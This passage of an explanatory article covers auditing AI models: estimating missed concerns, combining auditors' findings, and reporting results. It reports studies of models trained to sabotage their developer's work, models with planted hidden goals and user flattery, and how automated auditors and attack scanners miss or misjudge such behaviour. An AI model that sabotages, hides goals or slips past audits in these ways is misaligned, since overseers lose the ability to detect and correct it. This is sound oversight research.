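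| Entries matched by what they did, not by an exact ID | 89% in one setting, 40% in another | Loose matching of findings |
| Agents used a tool whose separate actions no log listed | 76% | Behaviour that no auditor's method can record |
| Entries lost in blocks of 12 | 56% | Auditors all skip the same part of the search |
| A fifth more entries lost for actions that one log could never record | 19% | Subtle concerns that every method tends to miss |

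Nothing in the results revealed these failures. In the last case, the intervals were barely wider than usual, so an analyst would have had no reason to doubt them.

Theodoro also tested the method on a running system while deliberately interrupting its logging. The interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical faults, and counting these as failures lowers the success rate from 97% to 90%. The estimate worked because one of the logs recorded the system's final state, while the others recorded each action as it happened. With only the two action logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs.

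Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on the estimate, including exact matching and at least one log of a different kind. The estimate doesn't show whether these conditions hold, so somebody has to check how the logs work. Before an audit, that means asking whether the auditors will use different methods and evidence. Even then, the result is best treated as a rough warning. Auditors have reason to keep looking if the estimate is 18 missed concerns, and even an estimate of zero isn't enough reason to stop.

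When an auditor can run hundreds of tests, the number of findings that turn up only once also helps indicate how much remains undiscovered. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapted methods for counting species to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer tries large numbers of inputs to make other software fail. If many species have been seen only once, there are probably more to find. Suppose an auditor sorts 200 transcripts by the main behaviour each one shows, and ten behaviours appear only once. The chance that the next transcript will show a new behaviour is then about 10 in 200, or 5%.

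By the same reasoning, if an auditor finds no sign of a behaviour in 2,100 independent transcripts, the behaviour probably occurs in fewer than one in 700 transcripts of the same kind. This estimate does not cover situations the auditor never tried, or behaviour the auditor would not have recognised.

### Anthropic's blind audit of five models

An audit that searches widely can still fail if its findings get lost afterwards. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it, and added two benign models for comparison.

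An internal version of Petri, the automated auditing tool, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 different starting instructions. A human auditor, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which of five models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly, with more than 97% confidence that each saboteur was a saboteur and less than 50% confidence that each benign model was. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

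On its own, the automated auditor reported only one of the three saboteurs. Its scores and summaries for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage by the other two as well, but that evidence was lost when the software combined thousands of transcripts into average scores and an overall report. The human auditor found this evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Averages easily hide rare events. Suppose 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 9 out of 10 for concern and the rest average 2. The overall average is 2.07, while a harmless but slightly more erratic model could average 2.1. This is roughly what happened here, because all five models, including the benign ones, showed more minor misbehaviour of various kinds than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues say that the automated auditor would have succeeded on its own if the comparison had been with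 the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The result is good evidence that people should look at the worst transcripts as well as the averages. It is weaker evidence about how well audits work in general, because the study had only one human auditor and five models, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide. The auditor also missed some of the evidence against them. A model that did its work slightly badly, in ways that looked like honest mistakes, would be much harder to identify from individual transcripts.

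### What pooling adds when the behaviours are known

In July 2025, Anthropic described an AI agent that investigated a model in which researchers had planted a hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with its first idea, so the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had another agent combine the findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

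This is a large gain but smaller than it could have been. Four independent investigations with a 13% chance each would include at least one success 43% of the time. Either the parallel investigations made the same mistakes or the combining agent failed to recognise some correct answers. The researchers had also used this test while developing the agent, so the figures may be too favourable.

A second agent held hundreds of conversations at once to search for concerning behaviour of any kind. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

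*AuditBench* shows that the choice of method matters as much as the number of attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 set-ups, and the best raised the success rate from 35.5% with ordinary chat to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write a wide range of opening texts for the target to continue. No method was best for every behaviour. Chat rarely revealed one behaviour, in which the model praised only certain users, and tools for inspecting the model's internal workings never made it easier to find. A tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

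Combining methods can therefore be more useful than repeating one. If a run with ordinary chat and a run with Petri's summaries succeeded or failed independently, at least one would find the deference to users 74% of the time, compared with 64% for the better method alone. For the animal-welfare behaviour, the figures would be 97% and 94%.

Auditors should search separately before sharing their findings. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them. In half of the runs with summaries, the agents used their questions to test ideas from the summaries, so they missed what Petri had missed.

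These success rates are partly generous because a run counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right. In a real audit, somebody would have to work out which guess that was. The rates also depend heavily on how the researchers trained the target models, averaging 51.3% for the easiest kind and 22.2% for the hardest. The investigating agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, so a stronger model might do better.

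### Changing who decides whether an attack worked

An audit result can change even when the model's answers stay the same. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, an open-source program that attacks a model in many ways and reports how often the attacks succeed. They collected about 23,000 answers from three models and judged the same answers with both Garak's own evaluator, which mostly looks for particular words and patterns, and a language model.

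The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of the answers in 22 of the 25 types of attack. They disagreed on more than half of the answers in six types, and on 97% in one. They may disagree, for example, when a word-matching rule counts a refusal as a successful attack because the refusal contains none of the expected phrases.

To estimate which evaluator was right, Erez and colleagues had a third model judge the answers without seeing the earlier verdicts. The third model agreed with Garak's evaluator 72% of the time and with the language model 89% of the time. It also agreed with a human annotator on 93% of 200 answers, although the annotator was one of the researchers. Garak's simple rules were more accurate than the language model for four types of attack, so replacing every rule with the language model was not the best choice.

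The choice of evaluator could shift reported success rates by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, though only if all of an evaluator's mistakes push the result the same way. Even so, a developer who switches evaluators between two versions of an assistant could mistake the effect of the switch for an improvement in safety. The developer should have the new evaluator judge the old version's saved answers before comparing the two versions.

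### Four ways to combine findings

When auditors report different findings, they have to combine them into one result. They can average their scores, take a majority vote, act on any single credible finding, or pool all the findings and have someone verify them. The right choice depends on how harmful a missed concern would be compared with a false alarm.

Averaging works for common behaviours where one instance does little harm. For example, a developer can check whether a new version of an assistant flatters users more than the old one by comparing each version's rate of flattery over many conversations. Averaging is a bad choice for rare, serious behaviour, as the January audit shows.

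A majority vote keeps false alarms low. It makes sense when acting on a false alarm does much more harm than missing a real problem, and when every auditor has judged the same thing. It works badly when auditors search independently, because it treats not reporting a behaviour as a vote against it. Under that rule, the usability evaluators would have thrown out the 46% of problems that only one of them found.

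Voting may not improve accuracy even when all raters judge the same answers. Erez and colleagues combined three language models by majority vote, and the combination was right 88.1% of the time, slightly less often than the best single model (89.3%). The two weaker models sometimes outvoted the stronger one.

Acting on a finding even when only one auditor reports it catches the most concerns but produces the most false alarms. In Dong's tests on code, each additional reading found more defects but also flagged more correct programs.

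| Readings pooled | Defective programs caught | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Eight, one model | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Twenty, three families of models | 48.2% | 36.0% |

The threshold for what counts as a finding can even reverse a comparison between auditors. When Dong counted only problems serious enough to block the work, the usual auditor caught 30.0% of the defective programs in eight readings, and a stronger model from another company caught about 4%. When minor comments counted too, the second model caught 59.1% and the first 34.5%. The second model had evidently noticed many of the defects but had not considered them serious. (The two ran with different settings, which may account for part of the gap.)

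Pooling auditors' findings and then verifying them keeps most of the benefit of acting on every finding and removes most of the false alarms. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* to look for mistakes in tests of AI agents. Experts had already identified 24 issues in one set of tests. The best single model found 54.2% of these, and five models together found 83.3%. Tu and colleagues treat the models' findings as suggestions for experts to check. The search covered 50 tasks and cost less than $15.

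Verification works partly because auditors who don't flag a behaviour have often overlooked it. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* reports usability researcher Rolf Molich's observation that evaluators who miss a problem mostly agree with it once somebody points it out. Some of them may just be deferring to the person who found it.

To see how the costs affect the choice, suppose three auditors consider 100 possible behaviours, of which 5 are real concerns. Each auditor independently reports a real concern 40% of the time and a harmless behaviour 5% of the time. A verifier confirms 90% of the real concerns and 10% of the harmless behaviours that reach them.

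| Rule | Real concerns reported, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| One auditor alone | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Majority of three | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Any single finding | 3.9 | 13.5 |
| Pool, then verify | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Following the majority finds fewer real concerns than relying on one auditor. Acting on every finding, even if only one auditor reports it, is better than following the majority if a miss is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm. Acting on every finding is better than pooling the findings and verifying them only if a miss is more than about 31 times as bad, ignoring the effort of checking about 17 findings. Real auditors share blind spots, so pooling would help less in practice.

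If a behaviour could cause a disaster, a developer can pause the release after any credible finding, meaning one with a transcript that somebody else can examine. The developer can then verify the finding to decide whether to continue the pause. For matters such as tone, pooling the auditors' findings and verifying them is enough.

In Dong's auditing system, a finding is "raised" when a model reports it and "verified" only when ordinary code can reproduce it. An auditor could use this kind of verification to confirm that the assistant gave a statistic that appears in none of its sources, but not to settle the dispute over its tone.

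Verifiers should also check whether supposedly harmless examples are harmless. Dong read every flag on examples meant to be free of faults and found that some of the flags were correct because the examples did contain faults. An auditor's false-alarm rate can therefore include errors by the people testing the auditor.

### What an audit report should state

Readers of an audit report need to know who chose what to look for, so the report should include the auditors' instructions and identify who wrote them. It should also record which methods each auditor used, how many conversations the auditors had with the model, and whether they saw each other's findings before finishing their own search.

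The report should then state the rules for matching and combining findings, and say whether the auditors chose both before seeing the results. If it estimates what they missed, it should give the size of each auditor's list and the overlap, so that readers can repeat the calculation. It should also give a false-alarm rate with any detection rate and name the evaluator for any attack success rate.

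Each finding should have its own entry, showing who found it unprompted and who endorsed it later. For the transcript, the entries could look like this:

| Finding | Found by | Endorsed by | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | A, B | A, B, C | Agreed |
| Disclosed medical detail | B, C | A, B, C | Agreed |
| Pressuring tone | C | B, C | Disputed: A thinks the advice was good for the user |
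| Flattery | A | A | Disputed: B and C saw it and rejected the concern |

The finders column counts the auditors who noticed a concern, and the endorsers column counts those who consider it a problem. A concern with one finder and three endorsers is hard to notice but not controversial, so the next audit should search for it more thoroughly. A concern with one finder and one endorser may be just as easy to notice, but the auditors disagree about whether it is a problem, and more searching won't settle that disagreement.

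The report should include any disputes that remain after verification, with each side's reasons and the name of whoever will decide. If the developer releases the assistant with the pressuring tone unchanged, readers should be able to see that two of the three auditors objected and who overruled them.
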